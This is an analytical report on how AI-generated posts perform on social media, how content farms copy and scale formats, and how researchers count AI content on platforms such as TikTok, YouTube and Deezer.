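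The audit is a limited guide to harm. Its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall, and the researchers measured reactions to single tweets. Milli and colleagues point out that Guess and colleagues (2023) found no significant effect of Facebook's and Instagram's ranking on political hostility over up to three months. The audit also cannot show whether ranking changed what people wrote. If ranking had already led people to write angrier tweets, the chronological feed would have been angrier too, and the comparison would understate the long-term effect.

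Ranking of this kind would presumably treat an AI-made post that provokes anger like a human-made one, since the scoring formula X released has no term for who or what made a post. But this is an inference from human-written tweets. None of these studies gives engagement figures for sexualised images of real people, such as those Grok made for users of X.

### Evidence that AI content fails

Most posts reach very few people. The median YouTube video has 39 views, according to Ethan Zuckerman's *How big is YouTube?*, while YouTube tends to recommend videos with at least 10,000. That median comes from a random sample that McGrady, Zheng and colleagues collected for *Dialing for Videos* (2023). *Shorter Is Different* (2024) reports that 36.1% of videos on the Chinese platform Kuaishou had ten views or fewer after a week. Among videos with at least one view, the most popular 0.1% received 58.8%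 of all views. These figures cover videos of every kind, but most AI videos probably get very few views too.

On the blogging site Medium, AI-written posts got less engagement than others. *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) examined 16,600 posts, half of which a detector had classed as AI-written. That half averaged 69 likes and 4 comments per post, compared with 128 likes and 7 comments for the rest. The gap appeared among authors with small, medium and large followings.

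Copying a successful AI video may not bring the same success. *The 2026 World Cup, Anime Edition* (Chowdhury and Chang, 2026) studied 2,021 Instagram posts of football stars drawn as anime characters, which together had about 490 million views. Every video in a random sample of 100 was AI-made. Half of the videos tested for reuse shared visual material with at least one other. Later uploads of the same material typically got less engagement, relative to the size of the account's audience, than the first one in the data. Viewers' boredom could explain this, but so could Instagram's ranking, which the company said in 2024 would favour originals over identical copies.

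People also respond less warmly when they believe AI made something. Sørensen's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* describes experiments at Copenhagen Business School in which the same post got less engagement when researchers labelled it as AI-generated.

### How AI content can both win and lose

The findings conflict partly because the Medium study compared AI-written posts with posts by other authors, while the main LinkedIn result compared posts by the same author. In Wu and colleagues' data, authors with a higher average AI score got about 1.4% less engagement for each 0.1 increase in that score, but each author's more AI-assisted posts did better than that author's other posts. A weak writer can gain engagement by using AI and still get less than a strong writer who uses none. However, authors who used more AI received more comments. They also asked for comments more often.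 The fifth of authors with the highest AI scores requested them in 3.4% of posts, compared with 1.0% for the lowest fifth.

Studies of typical videos can also miss the few that get most of the views. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 handmade videos get 200 views each. Of 1,000 AI videos, 990 get 10 views each and the other ten get 100,000 each. A typical AI video then gets a twentieth of the views of a handmade one, but the AI videos as a group get about five times as many. Researchers could therefore conclude that audiences ignore AI videos or that they love them, depending on whether they studied typical videos or hits.

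The penalty for AI content depends on readers recognising it as AI-generated. Wu and colleagues cite research showing that readers are bad at telling AI text from human text, and most of the LinkedIn posts in their study carried no AI disclosure. Readers who dislike AI writing can therefore still engage with it without realising.

Producers can also make up for weak posts by publishing more. On LinkedIn, the fifth of authors with the highest AI scores published an average of 5.3 posts in the sample, compared with 3.9 for the lowest fifth. Chowdhury and Chang ranked AI tools by the engagement of posts that mentioned them, and the ranking by total engagement differed from the ranking by average engagement per post. A tool's videos can dominate a feed because there are so many of them, even if the typical one does poorly.

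### The missing failures

Studies of popular posts are prone to survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a whole group by the members that succeeded. In the invented example from the previous section, about 4.8% of viral posts are bad. A researcher who collected only viral posts would find that figure but could not tell whether 1% of outputs were bad and viewers favoured them five to one, or 4.8% were bad and viewers had no preference. A new ranking system might help in the first case, and a safer model in the second.

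The X studies face this problem because somebody has to see a post before writing a note on it. The posts Drolsbach and colleagues collected averaged about two million impressions. They also found that AI-made posts tended to come from accounts with fewer followers. A politician's false claim may attract a note even if it spreads no further than usual, while a fake picture from an obscure account may attract one only if it spreads widely. Flagged AI posts would then seem more viral than AI posts in general, and adjusting for followers would not remove the bias, because the posts from small accounts that didn't spread would be missing from the data. Chrysidis and colleagues also had to exclude deleted posts and those from suspended accounts, which may have included some of the worst.

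The LinkedIn sample probably has too few ignored posts as well. Only 1.2% of its posts had no reactions or comments. The researchers started with a random draw from a commercial database, then added posts that the sampled authors had published, commented on or reacted to. An ignored post could be added through its author, but not through a reader's comment or reaction.

Two teams studying the same hashtag could disagree about how popular its videos usually are because they used different software to collect them. *WhichTok?* (2026) compares three ways of collecting TikTok videos for the same hashtags and keywords. The scraping service Apify returned videos with more views than the two methods that used an API, an official channel for requesting data. It also returned videos with more likes, comments and shares for most topics.

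The same item can also fail several times before it succeeds. *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators* (2015) cites Gilbert's 2013 finding that users had already posted over half of Reddit's popular images without success. The 2015 paper also reports that, among YouTube videos that became popular on Reddit and had more than a million YouTube views, 41% had first failed on Reddit at least once. A dataset that kept only the successful attempts would make their success seem due to the content alone, when it depended partly on timing or luck.

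### What a decisive test would need

A decisive test would start with every output that a model made during some period, including those that users discarded or posted without success. OpenAI's video service Sora came close to offering such a list before it closed in April 2026. Its feed showed every public video with its prompt, and *Measured from the feed* (2026) recorded about 3.3 million of these videos over 54 days. The record excludes private videos and doesn't show how many people watched copies on TikTok. The company HeyGen displays a count of videos that includes private ones, but gives no information there about their content.

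People who didn't know how popular each output was would then need to rate it separately for low quality, falsehood and harm. They could judge all the viral posts and a random few thousand of the rest, then compare the share of bad outputs in each group. With the invented example's figures, a million outputs would produce about 1,040 viral posts, of which 50 would be bad. If bad outputs had no advantage, only about ten of them would go viral.

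Finally, the researchers would need to know how many people saw each output, including copies on other platforms, and how many of those views came from ranking. To separate what ranking promotes from what people would have found and shared anyway, a platform could show new outputs in ranked order to some randomly chosen users and in order of posting to others. A company that runs both a model and a feed could match its record of outputs to its own viewing data.

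## How do content farms find and copy what works?

Content farms find a format that did well, use generative AI to produce variations on it, and post them in volume. They then check the statistics, drop the variations that failed and copy the ones that succeeded. They make money directly from the attention or by selling something to the audience it brings. Researchers know a fair amount about these methods because the posts are public, but much less about what the farms earn.

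### The routine

An AI video maker with more than 100,000 followers explains in Beijing Evening News' *雷人短剧披上水果外衣卷土重来* (2026) that producers already know from live-action short dramas which plots succeed, and only need to copy them with new characters and a few changed details. NPR's *This TikTok video is fake* (2025) describes a more literal case, in which an AI-made video took every word from a real creator.

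Some websites sell video ideas with the prompts already written. In a study of AI accounts on TikTok for the research group AI Forensics, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) examined one such site, Yapper.so, which promises to "Make Viral AI content". It shows example videos, some with their view and like counts, and offers prompts along with the video models to run them. The examples included fake clips of politicians and a video of a masseur throwing an elderly woman into a wall, so a beginner can copy a violent video without having to come up with the idea.

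Content farms then make variations of what works. Most videos on the ten most viewed accounts in the TikTok study seemed to come from a single prompt or slight edits of it. About a fifth of all the accounts tried several topics, which is a way to search for a hit. About two-thirds kept to one topic, which lets an account exploit a hit it has already found.

The platform's statistics then show which posts to repeat. Some farms may also delete posts that do poorly. The number of posts on 26 accounts fell during the month of the study, although TikTok could have removed some of the missing posts.

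### Why volume pays

Suppose that each post has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a hit, and that posts succeed or fail independently. The chance of at least one hit in n posts is:

1 − 0.999ⁿ

This gives about 10% for 100 posts, 63% for 1,000 and 95% for 3,000. Beijing Evening News reports that a practised worker can finish an AI drama in under an hour and make ten or more a day. At ten a day, one person would reach 1,000 posts in 100 days.

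This is profitable only if the hits earn more than all the clips cost to make. Stanusch and colleagues estimated from list prices that 10,289 of the clips they collected cost between $8,100 and $25,800 to generate, or about $0.79 to $2.51 each. If one post in 1,000 is a hit, it would have to earn roughly $790 to $2,510 to cover the cost of all 1,000. Ansheng, the Chinese producer of cat dramas, gets only $170 to $280 for a video with more than 10 million views, so a farm with those costs, odds and earnings would lose money.

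Copying a proven format can improve a farm's odds of a hit. If it raised the chance to 1 in 200 per post, 100 posts would have a 39% chance of producing at least one hit, and each hit would need to earn only about $160 to $500 for the farm to break even. Farms can also cut costs by using free video generators, or find ways to earn more from their audience.

The formula probably overstates the benefit of volume, because posts from one account are not independent. They share followers and a style, so they can all fail together. Viewers may also tire of them, or the platform may treat them as spam.

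### Facebook's image farms

DiResta and Goldstein (2024) documented an early version of this routine in *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth*, a study of 125 Facebook Pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. By April 2024 the median Page had 81,000 followers. One picture of a kitchen drew 40 million views, which put it among Facebook's 20 most viewed posts in the third quarter of 2023.

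The Pages posted images in batches of much the same style. One might post a few dozen wood carvings, then a few dozen watermelon carvings, then plates of sushi. Pages with no obvious connection used nearly identical captions, such as "Made it with my own hands" beside an invented person and their invented sculpture. One post used the same caption for a picture of Jesus as a crab, worshipped by other crabs, and got 209,000 reactions. Producers had evidently copied the caption without checking that it suited the picture.

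Facebook also showed these images to people who did not follow the Pages, so a farm no longer needed to build a following to reach a large audience. Posts of all kinds from unfollowed sources grew from 8% of views in the main feed in the second quarter of 2021 to 24% in the third quarter of 2023. The researchers began to see more AI images in their own feeds after clicking on some for the study. Two colleagues said they had seen such images before they started looking into the subject.

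Some farms took over Pages that already had followers. Fifty of the Pages had changed their names, and the old name often referred to an unrelated subject. A touring rock band's Page with about 9,400 followers became "Life Nature" in December 2023 and gained about 300,000 followers in roughly a week. The band's booking agent said that someone had hacked the Page. Other Pages had belonged to a church in Georgia and a windmill seller. Sudden jumps in followers suggested that some Pages were also using fake accounts to look popular.

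DiResta and Goldstein found the Pages by searching for repeated captions, following links between Pages, checking users' complaints and looking at their own feeds. They identified AI images partly by visible mistakes, such as a statue with three hands, so farms that hid their methods better are probably missing from the sample. They did not interview any Page owners, so they could only infer the owners' motives.

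### TikTok accounts in 2025

Stanusch and colleagues found a similar business on TikTok, this time with video. They followed 354 accounts that used AI to make nearly all their posts. Together the accounts had 43,798 posts and more than 4.5 billion views. Only 9,898 of those posts dated from the month of monitoring, August 13 to September 13, 2025, and the rest were older.

To find the accounts, the researchers set up a new TikTok profile in Italy. In three two-hour sessions, they watched AI clips to the end and skipped everything else within five seconds. TikTok then recommended more clips like the ones they had watched. The sample therefore contains accounts that TikTok was already recommending, and it overrepresents Italian content and sexualised images of women. It cannot be used to estimate what share of TikTok's AI accounts post harmful material, or how many farms never reach anyone's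 feed.

Within that sample, the researchers found several kinds of harmful or deceptive content:

- Almost a third of the accounts sexualised women's bodies, and some of the figures had childlike features.
- Twenty-two accounts specialised in young women on crowded trains, with scenes that ranged from physical closeness to apparent sexual assault.
- Eight accounts followed an antisemitic trend, and others posted fabricated interviews with immigrants or scenes of "invasion".
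- Some accounts imitated news reports, complete with the logos of real broadcasters.

One of the false-news accounts had more than 85 million views across 1,333 videos by mid-September. It disappeared in October, probably because TikTok removed it.

Yet none of the ten most viewed accounts that month specialised in sexualised women, although about half of the ten that posted most often did. The most viewed accounts tended to show toddlers, animals and other "cute" or sensational scenes. So producers' choices could explain much of the sexualised material in the sample, even if it had no special advantage in views.

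Posting more did not reliably bring more views either. The correlation between an account's uploads and its views was 0.20, so uploads accounted for only about 4% of the variation in views. No account was in the top ten for both. One account posted 167 satirical clips in the month and averaged 915 views. Another got 98 million views in total, helped by 40 videos that each passed 10,000. This is consistent with the chance-of-a-hit calculation, in which most farms can fail while a few do extremely well.

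### One format and its imitators

The AI fruit dramas of early 2026 show how quickly a format can spread. Daily Dot's *AI slop videos of cheating fruit are taking over TikTok* (2026) traces the craze to late February, when @trombonechef posted a video about a strawberry who cheats on her strawberry husband with an eggplant. The video passed 26 million views. On March 13, an account named Ai Cinema started *Fruit Love Island*, a parody of the dating show *Love Island*, and gained about three million followers in nine days.

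To plan its next episodes, Ai Cinema ran polls and asked viewers for ideas involving "drama," "messiness" and "backstabbing," according to The Express Tribune (2026). Every suggestion in the comments also counted as engagement. AFP's *AI generated Fruit Love Island takes TikTok by storm* reports that the most popular episode reached 39 million views in two weeks. By then, copycat accounts were publishing their own episodes, and spin-offs such as "Fruit Paternity Court" had appeared.

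UMSU (2026), a student publication at the University of Melbourne, reported that only 10 of the 22 original episodes were still online. *‘Fruit Love Island’ trend marks rise in AI-generated social media content*, in The Queen's Journal, attributes removals to mass reporting by TikTok users and says dozens of accounts then appeared on Instagram. Removing the videos had little effect on the format because anyone who had seen an episode could make another.

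*I Was Scrolling and Then I Saw a Pregnant Strawberry* (Riccio, 2026) examined 137 of these dramas from 61 Instagram accounts, in seven languages. The videos used almost the same melancholy music and the same stories of betrayal. A main female character behaved badly or was an object of shame in 73.7% of the videos, compared with 33.6% for main male characters. Pregnancy featured in 31.4%, and in about two-thirds of those the baby's appearance exposed an affair. Riccio argues that the stories carry sexist and racist ideas, and that the cute characters help them get past content moderation. The sample came from Riccio's own Instagram feed, so the percentages describe what one user saw.

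Riccio's findings suggest how imitation could spread harmful content that producers never specifically chose. A producer who sees a hit can't tell whether viewers liked the fruit, the music or the humiliation of the wife, so the safest course is to copy all of it. The sexism would then appear in every copy, even if it added nothing to the first video's success.

The format also changed as it spread. Reporters from Beijing Evening News watched more than 100 Chinese fruit dramas and found that over 70% were revenge stories, a staple of Chinese short dramas. The villain was often a dragon fruit and the domineering boss a durian. Some producers replaced the fruit with animals but kept the pregnancies and betrayals. By June 29, the three most popular short dramas on TikTok were about an unfaithful mango, a pregnant male seahorse seeking revenge and a pregnant cockroach whose partner betrays her,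 according to TMTPost's *水果AI、海马孕夫、蟑螂人......猎奇AI剧，为何霸榜海外？*.

### A pipeline that rewrites its own strategy

Software can now carry out most of this cycle. *An AI Factory for Technology Education* (Hernandez, Amado-Salvatierra and Hernandez Rizzardini, 2026) describes a system that writes tutorials about AI tools and promotes them on social media. The system published 26 documented guides between March and July 2026. Unlike a slop farm, it requires every factual claim to come from official documentation, and a person approves both the outline and the finished guide. But a farm could use the same feedback method without those checks.

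The system scans 11 YouTube channels and 8 Reddit forums for popular topics. It scores each topic, basing 40% of the score on how strongly the topic is trending and the rest on the available documentation and sources. The operator picks a topic, and an AI agent writes a guide on it and several versions of a promotional post. Readers who want the guide must comment with a keyword, and an automated message sends them the link.

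A separate program then collects the reactions and calculates a score for each post:

engagement score = reactions + 3 × comments + 2 × shares

Twice a week, an automated analysis uses these scores to update a strategy file. The file lists rules the writing agent must follow and ideas it must not try again. The system reads the file before it chooses the next topic and writes the next guide. The operator can overrule any rule.

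The best-known rule came from the first analysis period, when posts that opened with a contrarian claim scored 1.83 times the average. The system made this its default opening. In the second period, these posts scored about 1.29 times the average. The system also stopped favoring openings about the author's own experience after those did worst.

These comparisons rest on very few posts, 16 in the first period and 20 in the second. The rule in favour of keywords was based on 18 posts with a keyword and two without. The rule about openings was based on eight posts that opened with the reader, eight with the tool and four with the author, which averaged 340.5, 317.0 and 189.5. Monthly averages in the same period ranged from 176.8 to 448.1, a wider gap than any between the types of opening, so an opening used mostly in a good month could have looked effective by luck.

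The score also favours the system's own method of distribution, which asks readers to comment, because a comment counts three times as much as a reaction. The top post got 5,133 of its 5,670 points from 1,711 comments. A strategy based on this score will favour posts that get comments, whether or not anyone learns from the guides. Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge that they measured demand and did not test learning.

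Small samples matter less to a farm than to a scientist, because a farm loses little by following a false lead for a few days. In October 2026, a later version of the system produced guides for an average of $1.35 each, using 4 to 10 minutes of computer time. At that price, a farm could quickly publish enough posts to test a guess with a proper comparison. It could also use whatever raised the score, including lies, unless somebody wrote a rule against them.

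### How farms earn

Platform reward schemes are the most direct source of income, but many AI accounts do not qualify. TikTok's Creator Rewards Program requires more than 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in the past 30 days. Each video must last at least a minute and get at least 1,000 views. Stanusch and colleagues found that only 13% of the videos in their study were eligible. Of 129 accounts with enough followers, 89 also had enough views, and 62 of those had made at least one video longer than a minute.

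The length rule is awkward for AI producers because most of their clips lasted five to eight seconds. At list prices of $0.08 to $0.40 a second, a minute costs $4.80 to $24. Some producers padded their videos with several versions of the same scene. In one video, children fell into a hole, disappeared under cement and were saved by a cat in 35 seconds. The story then repeated with slightly different pictures, which took the video past a minute.

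Reward schemes can also pay for harmful advice. Science Feedback, which checks scientific claims, notes that accounts with AI-made "doctors" have attracted enough followers to meet the threshold for TikTok's scheme, though most do not openly sell anything. These accounts could therefore earn money from the scheme, but there is no evidence here that TikTok paid them.

Pages can also make money from advertising. The spam Pages in DiResta and Goldstein's study put a link in the first comment under a picture. The link led to a website full of advertisements, where the text sometimes also seemed to be AI-written. Scam Pages used similar pictures to offer products that did not exist or to collect personal details. In such cases the picture only has to attract people, and the harm comes from the website or scam it leads them to.

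Farms can also sell accounts that have built an audience. The buyer gets the followers immediately and can switch the account to a new subject. The many renamed Facebook Pages are consistent with such sales, but some had been stolen, and a name change doesn't show whether a Page was sold.

An account can lose engagement when it starts selling. Twelve TikTok accounts posted sponsored content or advertisements. Two of them had built audiences with other material, and their engagement fell steeply after they began promoting health supplements. Viewers may have disliked the advertisements, or TikTok may have shown them to fewer people.

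Some creators avoid this problem by selling courses to beginners. Thirty-eight of the TikTok accounts advertised AI tools or courses in their profiles. Beijing Evening News contacted several makers of fruit dramas and found that they used the videos' popularity to sell lessons. One, with 88,000 followers, charged 399 yuan (about $56). Three to five sales at that price would bring in as much as one of Ansheng's hits. The seller can profit even if the students never have a hit, and each student produces more copies.

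### When the pay rules change

If money drives this activity, changes in payout rules should affect it. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (Ichikawa, Sugano et al., 2026) offers a possible example from X. In posts that X had classified as Japanese, it identified 734,173 accounts that wrote mainly in Chinese and mostly repeated wording that other accounts also used. Between May 2024 and March 2026, these accounts published about 495 million posts of repeated text.

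On November 8, 2024, X began basing creators' pay on engagement from paying subscribers instead of on advertisements shown among the replies. Activity by the coordinated accounts surged on November 13. The pay change may have caused the surge, but the accounts might also have been trying to bury discussion of an attack on November 11, when a driver killed 35 people in the Chinese city of Zhuhai.

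Their posts fit the payout explanation better. During the surge, 2.4% of their text posts contained words connected with payouts, compared with 0.3% for other Chinese-language users. Only 3 of their 207,534 text posts mentioned the attack. Praise and good wishes made up 39.5% of their posts, and requests for likes or follows another 14.6%. The researchers suggest that accounts may have mentioned one another partly to inflate their engagement figures.

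Ichikawa and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is still tentative. Posts by ordinary Chinese-language users also rose about sevenfold on the day of the surge, so X may simply have changed how it classified posts. A second surge began in May 2025, when the coordinated accounts went from 85,000 posts a day to 953,000 overnight, and the researchers found no rule change to explain it. The study also provides little evidence about generative AI, because the researchers detected accounts by their repeated text and would have missed any that used a model to vary the wording.

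### A model of quality and cheap tricks

Pay attracts producers, but it does not determine how much effort they put into each post. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, study that choice with game theory. In their model, each creator makes one item and decides how much quality (q) and how many cheap tricks (t) to put into it. Tricks, such as a sensational title, raise engagement but make the item worse for viewers. In the paper's main example:

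engagement = q + t

cost to the creator = q + γt

value to the viewer = q − t/k + α

The cost of tricks relative to quality is γ, which is between 0 and 1. The viewer's tolerance for tricks is k, and α is the value of an item made with no effort. The platform excludes any item whose value to the viewer is below zero, because the viewer would refuse it, and recommends the remaining item with the highest engagement. The creator of that item earns 1, while the others earn nothing and still bear their costs.

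Tricks take less effort than quality to raise engagement, so creators add them until viewers would barely accept the item. To add more tricks, they must also improve the item enough that viewers still accept it. Quality and tricks therefore rise together, and even good items end up with clickbait titles.

Immorlica and colleagues checked this prediction with survey data on tweets, using likes as a measure of quality and anger as a measure of tricks. The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.13 in the ranked feed. Likes are a doubtful measure of quality, because people may like a tweet for its anger.

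The model's most surprising result is that making tricks more expensive can lower the quality that people consume. Take two creators, with k = 1 and α = 0. Viewers then accept an item only if it has at least as much quality as tricks, so creators use equal amounts of both. A unit of quality, together with the unit of tricks that goes with it, costs 1 + γ. Neither creator wants to be predictable, since the other could then win by spending slightly more. In equilibrium each spends a random amount between 0 and 1, and the larger of the two amounts averages 2/3. The average quality that viewers get is therefore:

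(2/3) / (1 + γ)

If tricks take no effort, this value is 0.67. If they take half as much effort as quality, it falls to 0.44, because creators put some of their effort into tricks and have less left for quality. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that publishing the ranking formula might improve quality, since creators would waste less effort working out how to game it.

This result assumes that all viewers have the same tolerance for tricks. When viewers differ widely, creators aim at separate groups, and each creator has less to gain from quality. The paper includes cases with N types of viewer and tricks that take no effort, in which the average quality consumed is at most 1/N, compared with 2/3 when the platform ranks by quality alone. Ranking by quality can then produce more engagement than ranking by engagement.

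Higher quality doesn't necessarily leave viewers better off either. If viewers are alike and plain items have some value to them, engagement ranking serves them worse than random recommendations. Under random recommendations, creators gain nothing by adding tricks, so viewers get plain items. Under engagement ranking, if tricks take no effort, creators add them until viewers get no value from the items.

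### What changes when AI cuts both costs

Generative AI can reduce the effort needed to raise quality, for instance by improving animation, and the effort needed to use tricks, for instance by writing 20 sensational titles at once. The same two-creator example shows how much the results depend on which effort falls further. The table gives averages for the item viewers see.

| Case | Cost of quality | Cost of tricks | Quality | Tricks | Value to viewer |
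|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Only tricks become free | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Both become ten times cheaper | 0.1 | 0.05 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 0 |
| Quality becomes cheaper than tricks | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 0 | 2.7 |

If the costs of quality and manipulation fall by the same proportion, creators use the savings to add more of both, and viewers gain nothing. Videos would look much better but would also be that much more manipulative. Viewers gain only if quality becomes a cheaper way to attract engagement than manipulation, which falls outside the paper's assumptions.

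Lower costs may also attract more creators. If costs stay the same but ten creators compete instead of two, the quality of the recommended item falls by about a fifth, from 0.44 to 0.35. The average quality of everything posted falls by four-fifths, from 0.33 to 0.07, because each creator has a smaller chance of being recommended and spends less. A platform could therefore fill up with low-effort posts while its recommendations get only a little worse.

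The model leaves out much of what content farms do. Creators in the model make only one item each, so they can't post 1,000 versions and wait for a hit. They also already know what viewers want, while a farm has to find out by testing.

The model is also a poor guide to deception because its viewers can judge an item before they accept it. A viewer who notices an item's tricks will refuse it unless it is good enough to make up for them. Someone who believes a forged news report has no reason to refuse it, so the farm can add as many tricks as it likes without adding any quality.

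## How much AI-made material do feeds show, and how good are the counts?

Reports on AI content often confuse three quantities: AI's share of uploads, of what feeds show, and of what people watch, read or hear. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI makes 50 of every 100 videos uploaded to a platform. If the ranking system favours other videos, AI videos might fill only 20 of every 100 places in a feed. If users skip most of those, AI videos might take up 5 of every 100 minutes watched. A reporter could then accurately give the AI share as 50%, 20% or 5%.

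To measure the effect of ranking, researchers need to compare the AI-made share of uploads with the AI-made share of what feeds show, on the same platform at the same time. Most published counts give only one of these shares.

### Music

Deezer, a French music streaming service, publishes figures for both uploads and listening. It was receiving 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in January 2025, when it introduced its detection tool, according to Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer* (2025). By October 2026 it was receiving nearly 90,000 a day, and on peak days these tracks made up more than half of all uploads, as Deezer's Wendel (2026) reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*.

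AI tracks probably average just under half of Deezer's uploads across all days. In January 2026, Deezer received 60,000 AI tracks a day, or 39% of uploads, which means it also received about 94,000 other tracks a day. If the number of other tracks has not changed, 90,000 AI tracks a day would be 49% of uploads.

Yet AI tracks get only 1% to 3% of streams. Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of fully AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning that someone had manipulated the play counts. The figure for the whole catalogue was 8%, according to Music In Africa's *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*. If 85% is right, genuine plays of AI tracks would make up 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams. AI tracks would also account for only 11% to 32% of fraudulent streams, so most of the fraud would involve other music.

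These figures don't prove that listeners have rejected AI music. Deezer has kept AI tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists since 2025, so its ranking system has had little chance to promote them. Also, the upload figure covers only new music, while the stream figure covers the whole catalogue, including decades of old songs, and new tracks by people may get few streams too.

AI tracks can also reach many listeners while making up little of what each listener hears. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October already had at least one fully AI track in their playlists. In the survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. If each newcomer had 500 independently chosen tracks, and AI had made only 1 track in 600, about 57% of newcomers would still have at least one AI track.

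The counts are also hard to compare because they seem to define AI music differently. Euronews' *Alarming study reveals that almost 40 per cent of music released globally* (2026) reports that almost 40% of the music released in July 2026 "used AI". That sounds broader than Deezer's definition, which covers only fully AI-made tracks, yet the percentage is lower than on Deezer's peak days. Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, says that partly AI-made tracks remain harder to detect, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Deezer to Launch AI Music Filter as Survey Finds User Demand* (2026).

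### Two new accounts

Kapwing, a company that sells video tools, has tested what YouTube and TikTok show to new users. For Kapwing's *AI Slop Report*, which uses data from October 2025, researchers opened a YouTube account, went through the first 500 Shorts and classified them by hand. They counted 104, or 21%, as AI-generated. They also counted 165 as "brainrot", meaning compulsive, nonsensical video that may or may not involve AI. Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report* describes the same test on a new TikTok account, with data from May 2026. This time they counted 294 of the first 500 videos, or 59%, as AI slop. (A subheading in the report has "One in Three", which doesn't match the count.)

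Kapwing describes the TikTok rate as nearly three times the YouTube rate, but seven months separate the tests, and the criteria may have differed. The TikTok count included videos with obvious AI visuals and low-quality compilations with clearly AI-generated scripts and voiceovers. Neither count measures quality well. A well-made video with obvious AI visuals counted as slop on TikTok, and a convincing forgery could have passed as human-made.

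If the 500 videos were independent random draws, the 95% margin of error would be:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share found and n is the number of videos. The margin is 3.6 percentage points for YouTube, giving a range of 17.2% to 24.4%, and 4.3 points for TikTok, giving a range of 54.5% to 63.1%.

The real uncertainty is larger, because a ranking system chooses videos partly from what the account has already watched. Kapwing's YouTube test may show this effect. None of the first 16 Shorts was AI slop or brainrot, which would happen only about 2% of the time if each Short had an independent 21% chance of being AI-made. The AI share then climbed steadily, according to The Decoder's *One in five YouTube Shorts shown to new users is AI-generated slop*. A tester may need to watch a suspicious video for longer to classify it, and the ranking system could treat the extra seconds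 as interest.

New accounts also differ from one another, for example in country and language. Suppose the true AI share varies between new TikTok accounts with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The margin of error for a single account then grows from about 4 points to 20, so the average for all new accounts could be from 39% to 79%. Watching 5,000 videos on the same account would barely reduce that margin. Watching 50 videos on each of ten accounts would cut it to about 7.5 points, with no extra viewing. The 10-point figure is invented, because a test with one account can't show how much accounts differ.

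The share of AI slop varies by topic. Kapwing also classified 10,742 videos featured on TikTok's pages for popular tags. AI slop made up 57.4% of the videos in the children's category, 35.0% in science and education, and 1.3% in fashion. Under #cartoonkids, only 3 of 100 videos were human-made. An account that happened to start with cartoons could therefore be shown a very different share of AI slop from one that started with fashion.

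The tests still give a rough idea of what a new user may see, though not of what an established user sees. A new account has no history, so its early feed depends more on what other people watched than on the tester's own taste. TikTok says it starts new accounts with popular content suitable for a broad audience, adjusted for location and language.

Stat Significant's *How Much of the Internet Is AI Slop?* (2026) uses Kapwing's YouTube result to claim that 21% of all the platform's short videos are AI-made, and suggests that TikTok and Instagram are probably similar. This treats one account's feed as a sample of everything on YouTube. Kapwing acknowledges that only Google can explain whether the result came from the ranking system or from the number of AI videos uploaded.

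Kapwing also identified 11 channels that posted AI slop among the 100 top trending YouTube channels in South Korea, with 8.45 billion views between them. This covers far more viewing than two test accounts could reveal, but we can't calculate AI's share of viewing without a total for all channels. The sample also includes only channels that had already succeeded.

### Search results on TikTok and Instagram

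AI Forensics studied search results rather than personalised feeds. In *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) examined the top 30 results for 13 hashtags in Spain, Germany and Poland. The hashtags included #trump, #zelensky, #pope, #health and #history, with translations, and none was specific to AI content.

The researchers collected TikTok results on two days in June 2025 and Instagram results on one, using new accounts. Two people then separately classified each post. They saw the pictures or video but no hashtags or AI labels, which might have influenced them. After a practice round, they disagreed on about 4% of posts and settled these by discussion.

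| Search results | Posts examined | Posts with AI imagery | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok, June 16 | 720 | 183 | 25.4% |
| TikTok, June 26 | 690 | 161 | 23.3% |
| Instagram, June 18 | 690 | 19 | 2.8% |

These shares come from the report's counts. Some of its printed percentages don't match them, including an overall figure of about 4.9% for Instagram.

The counts include posts that only partly used AI. On the first TikTok date, 60 of the 183 counted posts mixed AI imagery with other pictures, so posts with only AI imagery made up 17% of the results, the same percentage as on the second date. The coders could not classify another 3.65% of TikTok posts. A strict definition would therefore give a much lower number than a generous one.

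Stanusch and colleagues chose some of the subjects because AI images of them, such as the Pope in a Balenciaga coat, had already gone viral, so TikTok's 25% may be higher than the figure for ordinary searches. About 31% of the TikTok results were also duplicates that appeared under more than one hashtag or in more than one country. These duplicates count as exposure because users in each place could see them, but they add little independent evidence.

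The difference between the two platforms is more reliable than either percentage, because the same coders examined results for the same subjects and countries on both, only days apart. AI imagery was about nine times as common in TikTok's search results as in Instagram's. TikTok's users may have uploaded more of it, or its search system may have ranked it higher. More than 80% of the AI posts in TikTok's results came from accounts that posted mainly or only AI content.

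Over 80% of the AI imagery was photorealistic, but not all of it was deceptive. Most of the AI posts under #trump and #zelensky were satire, such as politicians drawn as toddlers, which few people would mistake for real footage.

### Articles and websites

The marketing agency Graphite published the best-known count of AI text on the web. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* uses a random sample of 55,400 English-language articles and lists, dated January 2020 to March 2026, from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Graphite ran each article through three commercial detectors and averaged the results.

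A year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, 35.9% of new articles were mainly AI-written. The share reached 49.6% in the first quarter of 2025 and was 49.9% a year later. An earlier version of the study, which used a single detector, gave estimates about 3.3 percentage points higher.

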